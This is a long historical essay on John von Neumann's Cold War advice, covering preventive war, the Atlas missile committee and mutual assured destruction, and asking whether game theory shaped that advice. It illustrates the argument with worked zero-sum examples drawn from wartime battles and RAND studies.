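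The senators were not much troubled. The headline of *Dr. von Neumann Backed for A.E.C* (The New York Times, 9 March 1955) reports a unanimous vote and a discussion of his support for Oppenheimer. Von Neumann described himself to a Senate committee as violently anti-communist and much more militaristic than the norm, which fits Blair's portrait. But a nominee who had just defended a man accused of communist ties had good reason to stress his anti-communism. He was also describing his general attitude, and a militaristic person might recommend many things short of starting a nuclear war.

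### The missile committee

In October 1953 Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official in charge of research, set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers, chaired by von Neumann, to review the country's long-range missiles. It met three times and reported on 10 February 1954. The report is a signed contemporary document, which is the best kind of evidence, but it gives the judgement of eleven people rather than von Neumann's alone.

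The main subject was Atlas, an intercontinental ballistic missile. The Air Force had required Atlas to land within 1,500 feet of its target, and nobody knew how to guide a rocket that accurately over thousands of miles. The committee saw that the hydrogen bomb had made this requirement unnecessary. The distance at which a bomb does a given amount of blast damage grows with the cube root of its power. A bomb equal to a million tons of explosive is about 67 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, so it does the same blast damage about four times as far away.

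The committee proposed allowing an error of two to three nautical miles, eight to twelve times the old limit, which made guidance much easier. New warheads were also expected to be lighter, so the rocket itself could be smaller. Tests that began in the Pacific in March 1954 confirmed that powerful, lightweight bombs were possible.

The members doubted that the existing contractor could manage the work, and called for a new organisation with exceptionally able people and little detailed government supervision. They thought a crash programme could produce a working missile in six to eight years. They were less enthusiastic about two cruise missiles, Snark and Navaho, which fly like pilotless aircraft.

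The government largely followed this advice. Von Neumann and others made the case to President Eisenhower in person in July 1955, and in September Eisenhower gave the missile the highest research priority in the country. Atlas passed its first full test in 1959. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to von Neumann, because a RAND study had reached nearly the same conclusions two days before the committee reported. His main contribution was probably his understanding of warheads, since the plan depended on how light a hydrogen bomb could be.

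The committee saw a need to hurry because it had reports that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range rockets. Von Neumann argued, correctly, that the Russians were probably building a similar weapon, and he pointed to the growing Soviet defences against American bombers. These arguments support having a missile that can get through, but they do not settle whether to use it to threaten retaliation or to strike first.

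### Can we survive technology?

Von Neumann gave the fullest public statement of his views in these years in *Can we survive technology?*, published in Fortune magazine in June 1955. He argued that new technology had outgrown the world's political units. Countries that were large enough for earlier weapons and industries were becoming too small, because the effects of one country's actions now spread far beyond its borders. Nuclear weapons and deliberate climate control were two examples. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought people would eventually be able to alter the weather on any scale they liked, but warned that "what could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done".

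The essay ends on a moderately hopeful note, though Fortune's editors later called it "characteristically pessimistic". Von Neumann observes that humanity has come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". He offers no general cure and expects any safety to come from intelligent judgement exercised day by day.

The essay begins from almost the same premise that Blair attributed to von Neumann, that the world has become too small for separate nations, but it does not recommend attacking anyone. The shared premise may not independently confirm Blair's account, because the same company published Fortune and Life, and Blair could easily have read the essay while writing the obituary. His summary of von Neumann's reasons may therefore reflect von Neumann's views in 1955 as well as those in 1945.

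### Whether he gave up preventive war

Nathanson writes that von Neumann abandoned the idea of a first attack once the Soviet Union obviously had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, but cites no letter or speech in which von Neumann announced the change.

The dates fit reasonably well with the idea that von Neumann changed his advice as Soviet forces grew. The last call to attack that Blair reports dates from 1950, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs and little means of dropping them on American cities. The 1951 letter recommends armament, the 1954 report recommends a missile, and the 1955 essay recommends patience. If von Neumann had wanted to strike because the Soviet Union was still nearly defenceless, he had reason to change his mind once it no longer was.

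But his official position changed in the same years. He joined the Commission's advisory committee in 1952 and became a commissioner in 1955, and a commissioner who called for war in Fortune would have caused the president serious trouble. He may have stopped repeating his opinion in public because he had changed his mind or because he held office. Private letters from 1952 to 1956 in which he discussed an attack would be the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. Without such evidence, Nathanson's account is plausible but unproved.

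### Mutual assured destruction

Many accounts credit von Neumann with the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and some also credit him with its abbreviation, MAD. Under this doctrine, each of two nuclear powers keeps a second-strike capability, meaning it can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking first. Each side must also leave its own population exposed, because good shelters or missile defences would weaken the other's threat.

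Von Neumann cannot have chosen the name "mutual assured destruction", because Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, coined it as a criticism in 1962, five years after von Neumann's death. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, developed the policy in the early 1960s, after the first submarines with nuclear missiles had made retaliation much more certain. The simpler idea of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate was older than the bomb, and two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, included it in a memorandum in March 1940.

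Nathanson makes the more modest claim that von Neumann "forcefully promoted" the doctrine after giving up on a first strike, but again he cites no document. Von Neumann came closest to the doctrine in his testimony when he said that both sides would be able to saturate each other, but he was reporting Oppenheimer's case against the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer regarded mutual saturation as a loss for the United States. Von Neumann, who wanted the weapon anyway, did not reply that mutual saturation would keep the peace.

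Supporting mutual assured destruction means accepting, or even welcoming, the enemy's ability to destroy one's own country. Von Neumann's recommendations all aimed at keeping the United States ahead. He helped build the weapons, but he did not propose that both sides should always be able to use them. The missiles and warheads he worked for later became part of the balance that McNamara described, which may be why the doctrine became associated with von Neumann.

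### Recommendations that can be judged

Advice is easier to judge when it is dated and specific. The table therefore leaves out von Neumann's 1955 essay, which is too general, and his description of himself to the Senate, which is not a recommendation. It gives the best evidence for each of his other pieces of advice. In the first four rows, the government did roughly what he favoured, though not necessarily because he favoured it.

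| Date | Recommendation | Best evidence | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | | | |
| After the war | Build more powerful atomic weapons | Later report by Blair | Built them |
| Late 1949 | Speed up the hydrogen bomb | His sworn testimony of 1954, in Polenberg | Truman ordered the work in January 1950 |
| November 1951 | Arm at the greatest possible rate | Signed letter to Strauss | Had already begun a steep rise in military spending in 1950 |
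| February 1954 | Begin a crash programme for Atlas, with a looser accuracy requirement | Report of the committee he chaired | Eisenhower gave it top priority in September 1955 |
| **War** | | | |
| After the war | Use atomic weapons before the Soviet Union has any | Later report by Blair | Did not attack |
| 1950 | Bomb the Soviet Union at once | Remark in Blair, from an unnamed source | Did not attack |

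## Whether game theory lay behind the advice

In November 1951, von Neumann wrote to Strauss that he expected war and therefore recommended rapid armament. He listed no strategies and assigned no payoffs, and he could have given the same advice if he had never worked on game theory.

The best proof that game theory influenced von Neumann would be a memorandum, written before he gave the advice, in which he set out the choices open to Washington and Moscow, put numbers on the outcomes and derived his recommendation from them. It would be more convincing if he had changed the recommendation after changing a number, because people also use mathematics to justify conclusions they already hold. An entry in Morgenstern's diary recording such an argument would be weaker but still useful evidence. A resemblance between the advice and a game proves very little, since almost any advice about an enemy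 resembles some game. Neither Field nor Zagare cites such a memorandum, although it would have settled their dispute about what von Neumann believed.

### Heims and his reviewers

In 1980 Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian, published *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener*. Wiener, an American mathematician, proposed cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and opposed military research after 1945. Heims tied both men's politics to their mathematics and upbringing. Von Neumann's game theory deals with calculating players who each pursue their own interest, and Heims saw the same outlook in von Neumann's attitude to the Soviet Union.

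The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) reviewed Heims's book and took its thesis to be that Wiener was moral and von Neumann immoral about the uses of science. He complained that Heims "often assumes what he has undertaken to prove". For example, Heims attributed Truman's use of the atomic bomb solely to a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union and called Eisenhower's proposals for peaceful nuclear energy a "benign veneer", without arguing for either claim. These examples concern two presidents, so they count against Heims's fairness more than against his account of von Neumann. The physicist Rudolf Peierls also reviewed the book, and in the exchange of letters that followed, Heims protested that Peierls cared more about defending von Neumann's memory than about the issues Heims had raised.

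A bigger problem for Heims is that a likeness between a man's politics and his mathematics doesn't show which influenced the other. A suspicious person may enjoy a theory about opponents, and von Neumann published his first paper on games at 24, long before he advised anyone about the Soviet Union.

One way to look for an effect of the theory is to ask whether other people who learned it came to favour an attack. According to Field, John Williams, the chief mathematician at RAND, pressed for preventive war. But Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, used game theory in his research and came to oppose the strategists who wrote scenarios for nuclear war. In *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, a review of recent histories, Weintraub (2016) adds that members of Rapoport's circle helped lead the university's teach-in against the Vietnam War.

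### Prisoner's dilemma or zero-sum game

Field calls it "indisputable" that von Neumann regarded the confrontation between the superpowers as a prisoner's dilemma. He cites William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, among other books, for von Neumann's reasoning, but Zagare found that Poundstone thought it "unlikely" that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 explicitly saw the conflict that way. If von Neumann pictured it as a game at all, Poundstone found it "more plausible" that he had a zero-sum game in mind. The two descriptions are incompatible, because both players can gain by cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a zero-sum game.

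Poundstone was guessing too, as his "if" shows. The notice of his book in American Heritage omits his doubts and attributes von Neumann's mistake to the prisoner's dilemma, which it describes as having no correct answer.

Field also infers the game from the advice. He argues that von Neumann cannot have been thinking of chicken, because chicken rewards a player for making threats, and von Neumann wanted to attack without threatening first. In Field's reconstruction, the only options were to attack immediately or to wait. This is close to circular, since Field then uses the game to explain the advice.

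The same advice can come from a calculation that involves no game. Suppose an official rates the harm from a war now at 1 and the harm from a war in ten years, against a better-armed enemy, at 5. He will prefer to attack now if he thinks the later war is more than 20 per cent likely, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. The official forecasts the enemy's behaviour as he would the weather, whereas a minimax strategy needs no such forecast. Von Neumann made a similar forecast in his letter to Strauss when he called a collision very probable.

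The dates also weaken Field's argument. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950. Blair dated von Neumann's first calls for an attack to the years just after the war, so the formal game cannot have produced them, though it could have strengthened his opinion by the time of the remark about one o'clock. Field points out that von Neumann followed the later work on non-zero-sum games, including Nash's. But Weintraub describes Nash's equilibrium as distant in concept and purpose from the solutions that von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed for games with several players. They had concentrated on which players would form coalitions and how the members would divide the gains, so it is odd to credit von Neumann with an argument that depends on two isolated players and Nash's definition of equilibrium.

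### Hungary, Nazism and the Soviet Union

Von Neumann had reasons for hostility to the Soviet Union that were unrelated to game theory. In 1919, when he was 15, a communist government under Béla Kun ruled Hungary for about four months, and his father, a banker, took the family abroad. Von Neumann told the Senate committee in 1955 that he had opposed Marxism for as long as he could remember, and especially since that experience. As a nominee he had an interest in saying so, but his family did go abroad in 1919.

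The rise of the Nazis may have taught von Neumann that waiting is dangerous. He came from a Jewish family and had taught in Berlin, and Ulam remembered his forecasts of the Second World War as mostly right. Someone who had foreseen one catastrophe while governments hesitated might well trust his own forecast of the next. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann had read widely in history, which gave him many examples of rival powers that went to war. McCarthy offers the simpler explanation that Soviet expansion after the war alarmed him.

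Another reviewer of Heims, Andersen, describes von Neumann in *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides* as a status seeker with a "proclivity for service to the wealthy and powerful". That might explain why he sat on so many committees, but it does not explain his advocacy of preventive war well. Truman and Eisenhower both refused to approve an unprovoked attack, and an adviser who mainly wanted to please them would have recommended something else.

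Many people who knew no game theory gave similar advice. Field lists several:

- General Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the capacity of any unreliable power to make atomic weapons.
- William Laurence, the science correspondent of The New York Times, proposed an ultimatum in 1948: the Soviet Union would close its atomic plants or face nuclear war.
- The philosopher Bertrand Russell spoke in favour of preventive war in London in November 1948.
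- Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in August 1950 that the United States should become the first "aggressor for peace".

In July 1950, about one in seven Americans agreed that the country should declare war on Russia immediately, so people could reach von Neumann's conclusion without game theory. Game theory may still have influenced von Neumann himself, as Ulam thought possible, but the recollection that O'Neill took from York suggests it did not.

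Politics may also have influenced von Neumann's mathematics. According to Blackwell's summary of Robert Leonard's history of game theory, von Neumann did much of his work on the theory in the 1930s, amid antisemitism and political upheaval, when he turned it into a theory of social organisation. Weintraub, following Leonard, writes that von Neumann was trying to understand the conflicts between individuals and groups that he believed had destroyed European civilisation. If so, the same experiences could have shaped both the theory and the advice, and the likeness Heims saw between them would be real even though neither caused the other.

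### What von Neumann claimed for the theory

Von Neumann had large ambitions for game theory, mostly in economics. He thought the calculus economists relied on was too narrow for problems in which individuals and groups come into conflict. In October 1947, according to Morgenstern's diary, he said Paul Samuelson, then the rising star of American economics, would not absorb game theory "even in 30 years".

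Von Neumann was more careful about what the theory could already do. In their 1944 book, he and Morgenstern stressed that their theory was "thoroughly static" and that a dynamic one would be preferable. They meant that it describes settled arrangements among players but not how the players reach them. This seriously limits its use for advice on preventive war, because the argument for such a war depends on how the balance of power will change.

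Von Neumann did extend game theory to one military subject. In October 1947, George Dantzig, an Air Force mathematician, visited him to discuss linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. Dantzig later recalled that von Neumann quickly conjectured that linear programming problems were equivalent to two-player zero-sum games. The conjecture was correct, but it concerned the mathematics of planning and had no bearing on whether to attack another country.

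The papers on games that von Neumann published after the war dealt with computing solutions, poker, and assigning people to jobs. By then he was spending more of his time on computers and the brain. He did not use game theory in his Fortune essay on the dangers of technology, where he could have explained it to a wide audience. His published work does not settle whether game theory lay behind his advice, since he did much of his military work in secret. But if he had modeled the Soviet rivalry as a game for the Air Force, his colleagues at RAND would have been the people most likely to develop the model further.

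### What RAND did with game theory

According to The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*, game theory gave superpowers the conceptual tools they now use to decide whether to wage war. Paul Erickson's history *The World the Game Theorists Made*, which Weintraub reviews, describes more modest uses.

During the war Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed a government panel on applied mathematics, developed the idea of "military worth", a single number for the gains and losses from an operation. In a 1945 study of aerial warfare he compared it to utility and referred readers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. A commander who loses two bombers while destroying a bridge needs such a number to judge whether the raid was worthwhile. The number depends on someone's judgement of what the bridge is worth, which game theory does not provide.

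RAND took over this programme, and Williams steered its mathematicians towards games that might help in air warfare. They worked on duels, in which each side gets more accurate as the range closes, but waiting risks letting the other fire first. In a "silent" duel, neither side can tell whether the other has already fired and missed. They also studied pursuit, such as fighters chasing bombers. These were true games, with an opponent who chooses and a provable solution, but they dealt with when a pilot should fire rather than whether a president should start a war.

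After the war, budgets shrank and the armed forces had to choose between programmes. Much of the mathematics of two-player games survived as linear programming. Air Force analysts used programming methods to work out the resources needed for the Berlin Airlift of 1948–49, which supplied West Berlin during a Soviet blockade. Although the blockade was a move by an opponent, the analysts only had to calculate how to deliver the cargo. Erickson concludes that the theory of two-player zero-sum games had become a theory of optimisation, the kind of mathematics that von Neumann and Morgenstern had wanted to replace in economics.

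Military money also influenced which mathematics people did, and this influence is easier to document than game theory's influence on the generals. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science notes that military funding was significant in the early development of game theory. The Office of Naval Research supported the Princeton mathematicians around Albert Tucker, including Nash. Philip Mirowski's *Machine Dreams* gives military research a still larger role. According to The Mises Review's *Games Economists Play* (2002), Mirowski presents game theory as von Neumann's first tool for rebuilding economics.

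In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) makes the much stronger claim that game theory "grounds nuclear strategy". She argues that it favours preparing to fight and win a nuclear war rather than relying on mutual assured destruction. The RAND analyst Herman Kahn held this position, which she says had prevailed by 1980. But she also writes that Schelling used the prisoner's dilemma to defend mutual assured destruction, so the same theory served both doctrines. She acknowledges that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s because it had not produced a science of warfare. Her argument is mainly about how later strategists defined rational choice, and she says little about advice von Neumann gave before his death in 1957.

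Even when the Air Force adopted an idea associated with RAND, it may have done so for other reasons. In 1958 its chief of staff, Thomas White, complained about talk of restraint in nuclear war. Two years later he supported "counterforce", a strategy of attacking the enemy's weapons and sparing its cities. Field, who draws on Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, attributes the change to the Navy's new Polaris submarines. Their missiles were accurate enough only to hit cities, so counterforce preserved a mission and a budget for the Air Force.

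### The bomber-basing study

RAND's best-known contribution to nuclear strategy in von Neumann's lifetime was a study of where to keep bombers. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues began it in 1951 and finished the main report in 1954. The Air Force planned to fly many of its bombers to overseas bases at the start of a war. Bases near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target but were also easier for Soviet bombers to reach.

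Wohlstetter's group compared several ways of basing the bombers by cost and how much of the force would survive an attack. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. This was systems analysis, which compares whole military systems, including bases, aircraft, fuel and repairs, by what they cost and achieve under various assumptions.

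Taking the enemy into account could change the choice of bomber bases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, for the same money, 100 bombers would reach their targets from forward bases and 80 from bases at home if nobody interfered. After a surprise attack, only 20 would get through from the forward bases and 60 from home. A planner who ignores the enemy chooses the forward bases, while one who prepares for the worst chooses the bases at home, following the same cautious logic as a minimax strategy.

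But the study did not meet O'Neill's standard for a game model. The analysts considered what Soviet bombers could do to each arrangement, but did not derive a best strategy for the Soviet government or ask whether it would gain by attacking. They spent most of their effort on distances, repair times and costs. The study also aimed to ensure that American bombers could retaliate after a Soviet attack, which is quite different from the purpose of preventive war. Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, dismissed such worries. According to Field, he trusted secret reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union to give him enough warning to get his aircraft into the air.

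### Schelling's idea of stability

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent 1959 at RAND, wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that in international strategy "the promise of game theory is so far unfulfilled". He seems at first a better example of game theory shaping strategy because he recalled spending between 100 and 200 hours on the standard textbook, Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*, and filled parts of his own book with payoff tables.

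Schelling's most influential idea was that a nuclear balance can be stable or unstable. The historian Benjamin Wilson traced this idea to Keynesian macroeconomics, the study of national income and spending, rather than to the logic of deterrence games. Schelling had worked in that field earlier in his career.

Economists use a formula called the multiplier to work out how far extra spending will raise national income, and the idea is easy to apply to a crisis. Suppose one government puts some of its forces on alert, the other responds with a step half as large, the first responds with half of that, and so on. The steps add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the crisis settles down. If each response is r times as large as the last, the total is given by the multiplier, 1/(1 − r), as long as r is less than 1. When r is 1 or more, the steps don't shrink, and a small alarm can grow into a war.

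Neither government in this example works out a best strategy. Each just reacts, and the outcome depends on how strongly. Stability in the prisoner's dilemma also differs from what strategists meant by the word. If the players are nuclear powers choosing whether to attack, the stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is for both to attack. When strategists called the nuclear balance stable, they meant that neither side was likely to attack.

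## Zero-sum models of combat and of the nuclear rivalry

The minimax theorem of 1928 applies to two players with exactly opposed interests, and some parts of a war come close to that. A fighter pilot wants to stop a bomber and the bomber's crew want to get through, so whatever helps one side harms the other. The war as a whole may be different, because it can leave both countries worse off than peace would have. An analyst who treats the nuclear rivalry as a zero-sum game may conclude that each side should strike at once, but that conclusion results from the payoffs the analyst assumed.

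### A game with two targets

Suppose an attacker can bomb either a factory worth 3 or a depot worth 1. The defender can guard only one of them, and an attack on a guarded target achieves nothing. The table gives the attacker's payoffs, which are also the defender's losses.

| | Defender guards the factory | Defender guards the depot |
|---|---|---|
| **Bomb the factory** | 0 | 3 |
| **Bomb the depot** | 1 | 0 |

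As in the earlier game with two cities, neither side should make the same choice every time. If the defender always guards the factory, the attacker will bomb the depot and get a payoff of 1 each time.

If the attacker bombs the factory with probability p, he averages 1 − p when the defender guards the factory, since only his attacks on the depot succeed, and 3p when she guards the depot. Raising p lowers the first average and raises the second, so his worst-case average is highest when the two are equal. Setting 1 − p = 3p gives p = 1/4 and an average of 3/4. If the defender guards the factory with probability q, she loses an average of 3(1 − q) when he bombs the factory and q when he bombs the depot. These are equal when q = 3/4, which makes her average loss 3/4 as well. He can guarantee an average gain of at least 3/4, and she can guarantee an average loss of no more than 3/4, so the value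 of the game is 3/4.

The attacker bombs the richer target only one time in four, although most people expect him to favour it. He chooses his probabilities so that the defender does no better by guarding one target than the other. Because she has more to lose at the factory, a small chance of attack there is enough to keep her guarding it, and three quarters of her average loss comes from the depot. If the factory's value rises from 3 to 9, he bombs it only one time in ten and she guards it nine times in ten, so the value of the game rises only from 0.75 to 0.9.

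Soldiers have invented mixed strategies themselves. O'Neill retells an account of British convoys in Malaya. Insurgents could either storm a convoy or snipe at it, and the British could protect it with different formations. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand, and a comrade's guess decided the formation. The insurgents could not predict the result, but the method gave about even odds, which may have been the wrong mixture. If a defender guarded the factory only half the time, an attacker who noticed could always bomb it, and she would lose 1.5 on average, twice as much as she needs to. The theorem gives the right proportions, but only experiments can show whether people find them.

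### Haywood's two battles

Colonel Oliver Haywood began comparing von Neumann's theory with American military doctrine in 1950, as a student at the Air War College. His article *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) analysed two decisions from the Second World War. According to Ravid's *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* (1990), Haywood's article became one of the most cited in military operations research.

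One decision came before the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943. A Japanese convoy was about to carry troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. It could sail north of the island, where forecasters expected rain and poor visibility, or south, where they expected clear skies. Either route took three days. General George Kenney, who commanded the US Fifth Air Force, had to decide where to concentrate his aircraft. Koudela, in *A gazdaságtudomány ajándéka a nemzetbiztonságnak*, reproduces Haywood's table, which counts the days of bombing that Kenney could expect:

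| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Search north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Search south** | 1 | 3 |

If Kenney searched in the north, he would lose a day either to the rain or to moving his aircraft south. If he searched in the south, he would lose two days if the convoy was in the north and none if it was in the south. Searching north therefore guaranteed him two days of bombing. The Japanese could hold him to two days by sailing north, but risked three by sailing south. Because the two guarantees match, neither side needs to randomize, and neither would gain by changing its choice even if it learned the other's. Game theorists call this pair of choices a saddle point.

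Both sides chose the north, and Allied aircraft sank all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers. Koudela still defends the Japanese decision, because the Japanese did not know that the Americans had a new bombing technique. Deadlier bombing would not have changed which route was better, because it multiplies every number in the table by the same factor. It might have changed the decision to send the convoy at all, but Haywood's table does not include the option of staying in port.

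The other decision came in August 1944 near Avranches, in Normandy, where American forces held a narrow gap. General Omar Bradley could use his reserves to defend the gap, send them east against a German withdrawal, or keep them where they were for a day. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack the gap or withdraw. Haywood ranked the outcomes without measuring them. Here 1 is the worst for Bradley and 6 the best:

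| | Kluge attacks | Kluge withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Defend the gap** | 2 (gap holds) | 3 (weak pressure on the withdrawal) |
| **Send reserves east** | 1 (Germans cut the gap) | 5 (strong pressure) |
| **Wait a day** | 6 (gap holds, Germans encircled) | 4 (moderate pressure) |

Bradley's cautious choice was to wait, which guaranteed him at least 4, and Kluge's was to withdraw, which limited Bradley to at most 5. The two numbers differ, so the game has no saddle point, and each general could gain by learning the other's plan. Bradley did wait, and Kluge decided to withdraw, but Hitler ordered Kluge to attack, and the result was a disaster for the Germans.

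Ranks are enough to find the cautious choices but not the right mixture. Waiting is always better for Bradley than defending the gap, so he should mix only waiting and sending the reserves east. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, he should send them east one time in three. If encircling the Germans is worth 20 instead of 6, he should send them east four times in five. Waiting is how he tries for the encirclement, so he tries for it less often when it is worth more, as in the target game. Nobody could have told Bradley whether the right number was 6 or 20.

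O'Neill, citing Ravid, reports that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to his general, and that the story of Bradley's foresight had protected this secret. If Bradley knew that an attack was coming, waiting was his best reply. Both the intercept and the minimax rule explain his decision, so the battle is not evidence that commanders reason as the theory recommends.

The Battle of the Bismarck Sea raises the same difficulty, though accounts differ on how much Kenney knew about the convoy's route. Radio intercepts revealed its origin, destination and date but not its route, according to *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016). The Naval Historical Society of Australia adds that Kenney ordered an analysis of known Japanese sea routes, and that the route to Lae proved regular. The Royal Australian Air Force says planners deduced the likely route from codebreaking and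 other data.

### Enemy capabilities and enemy intentions

A commander can prepare for what the enemy is able to do or for what he thinks the enemy will do. American doctrine required him to choose the course with the greatest promise of success given the enemy's capabilities. Haywood compared this rule to von Neumann's theory and called it conservative. Officers did not learn it from game theory, since the Naval War College's 1936 manual, *Sound Military Decision*, already included an examination of enemy capabilities eight years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

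Haywood used Pearl Harbor to illustrate the danger of relying on an enemy's intentions. According to Cantwell's (2003) summary of the argument in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, Japan was able to bomb Hawaii, and a strategy based on that ability would have led to better defences, whatever Washington believed about Japanese plans.

Kenney's table shows how much bombing time a cautious commander can give up. In January 1943, according to HistoryNet, a Japanese convoy from Rabaul had taken the shortest route, south to Lae. If Kenney had expected the next one to do the same with probability s, searching north would still have given him two days of bombing, and searching south would have given him an average of (1 − s) + 3s = 1 + 2s days. Searching south is therefore better if s is more than a half. Compared with searching north, it would have gained him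 a day of bombing if the convoy went south and lost him a day if it went north. Haywood thought game theory useful for this kind of calculation, which shows a commander how much he risks by departing from doctrine.

Cantwell, a US Army officer, recommended that staffs use zero-sum games to choose between plans, partly because a commander who has prepared for the worst should meet few bad surprises. He conceded that an army seldom has enough troops to cover everything the enemy might do, and that a mixed strategy works on average, but battles rarely recur under the same conditions.

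Cantwell applied the method to the German defence of East Prussia in 1914. In the solution he computed, the Germans would defend along the Vistula river with probability 0.923. This mixed strategy had a value of 9.462, while always defending there guaranteed 9. The payoffs started as a ranking of outcomes, so the extra 0.462 has no clear meaning. The German commanders attacked instead, and destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg. A minimax strategy often gives up the chance of such a victory in return for safety, though the victory doesn't prove that attacking was wise.

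Cantwell also doubted that whole wars are zero-sum. After the 1991 Gulf War, the allies had achieved their objectives, and Saddam Hussein's government counted its own survival as a victory. He thought this objection was weaker for a single engagement, where one side's loss directly benefits the other.

### Duels and the division of forces

One of the earliest military games came from the war against submarines. Philip Morse, who had led the US Navy's antisubmarine research group, imagined a submarine that must pass through a corridor of varying width and spend some of the time on the surface. He and a colleague calculated mixed strategies for when it should surface and where aircraft should search. O'Neill doubts that anyone ever used the theory to direct a real patrol.

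At RAND the urgent problem was how to stop a bomber carrying an atomic bomb. The Black Vault, an online archive of released documents, lists a July 1949 RAND memorandum on a duel between a bomber and a fighter. In a "noisy" duel, unlike a silent one, each side knows when the other has fired. Suppose each has one shot. If the bomber fires first and misses, the fighter can close in until it cannot miss. The fighter should therefore hold its fire while the bomber is more likely to miss than the fighter is to hit. It should fire when the two chances of hitting add up to 100 per cent, for example when the fighter's is 40 per cent and the bomber's is 60. Firing then gives the fighter a 40 per cent chance of success, and so does letting the bomber fire first, because the bomber would miss 40 per cent of the time. The analysts counted only whether the fighter destroyed the bomber, not whether the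 fighter survived, which was reasonable when one bomber could destroy a city.

Another group of games, called Colonel Blotto games, concerned how to divide forces. In a version that Borel described in 1921, two commanders each divide one unit of force among three positions, and whoever has more at two of them wins. A commander who puts a third at each position loses to one who puts a half at two of them and nothing at the last. That division loses to 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so any fixed plan can be beaten. O'Neill explains that these games found fewer military uses than expected because two armies seldom meet at several places at once, each in numbers the other did not foresee.

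Air forces face a harder allocation problem because every day they must divide their aircraft among supporting troops, intercepting enemy planes and bombing airfields. Today's best choice depends on what the enemy will do tomorrow. The mathematicians Leonard Berkovitz and Melvin Dresher solved a simplified model of an air war in 1959, but realistic versions remained too difficult to solve.

Zero-sum models influenced policy most clearly in missile defence. In Prim–Read theory, named after its two originators, a defender divides interceptors among several sites, and an attacker who knows the plan chooses how many warheads to send to each. The theory shows that some ways of dividing the interceptors are best however many warheads the attacker has. In 1964 General Glenn Kent of the US Air Force used it in a secret study of how to make nuclear war less destructive. His group concluded that a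 large missile defence would be expensive, and that the Soviet Union could counter it more cheaply by adding missiles. O'Neill considers this the most solid use of game theory in policy. He argues that it strengthened the case for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Although the battle in Kent's model was zero-sum, the treaty could benefit both countries by saving them money and avoiding an arms race.

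Such successes were rare. Dalkey (1964) recalled in *Games and Simulations* that enthusiasm at RAND died down quickly for two reasons. Games with interesting military content were too hard to solve, and the zero-sum theory does not fit general nuclear war, which both sides can lose disastrously.

### A zero-sum game between nuclear powers

To treat the nuclear rivalry as a zero-sum game, as Poundstone thought von Neumann might have done, an analyst can score only relative position, meaning how far ahead of its rival a country ends up. Suppose a country that strikes alone gains 5, a country that is struck without striking loses 5, and the balance stays at 0 if both strike or both wait. The American payoffs are:

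| | Soviet Union strikes | Soviet Union waits |
|---|---|---|
| **United States strikes** | 0 | +5 |
| **United States waits** | −5 | 0 |

For the United States, striking strictly dominates waiting. It gets 0 rather than −5 if the Soviet Union strikes, and +5 rather than 0 if the Soviet Union waits. The same holds for the Soviet Union, so both strike. The model assigns the resulting general war the same payoff as peace, 0 for each side.

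A zero-sum game cannot represent two governments that would both rather avoid general war. If the United States prefers peace to general war, then in such a game the Soviet Union must prefer general war to peace, whatever payoffs the modeler chooses.

The recommendation to strike depends on the scoring, as a look at the losses behind the scores makes clear. These are invented, in arbitrary units:

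| Outcome | US loss | Soviet loss | US score, relative position | US score, own losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States strikes | 1 | 6 | +5 | −1 |
| Only the Soviet Union strikes | 6 | 1 | −5 | −6 |
| Both strike | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

A government that counts only its own losses should wait if it expects the other to wait, because 0 is better than −1. It should strike only if it expects to be attacked. Striking is no longer the dominant strategy, although the weapons and the damage are the same.

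Few governments would be wholly indifferent to an enemy's losses, so suppose Washington values each unit of Soviet loss at k units of its own. Striking a Soviet Union that waits then scores 6k − 1, which is better than peace if k is more than 1/6. Suppose instead that Soviet retaliation is far more destructive, so that after the same strike the United States loses 100 and the Soviet Union loses 105. Striking is then better than peace only if k is more than 100/105, or about 0.95. The relative score is +5 in both cases, so scoring by relative position does not reflect the growth of the Soviet ability to retaliate, the most important military change between 1946 and 1957.

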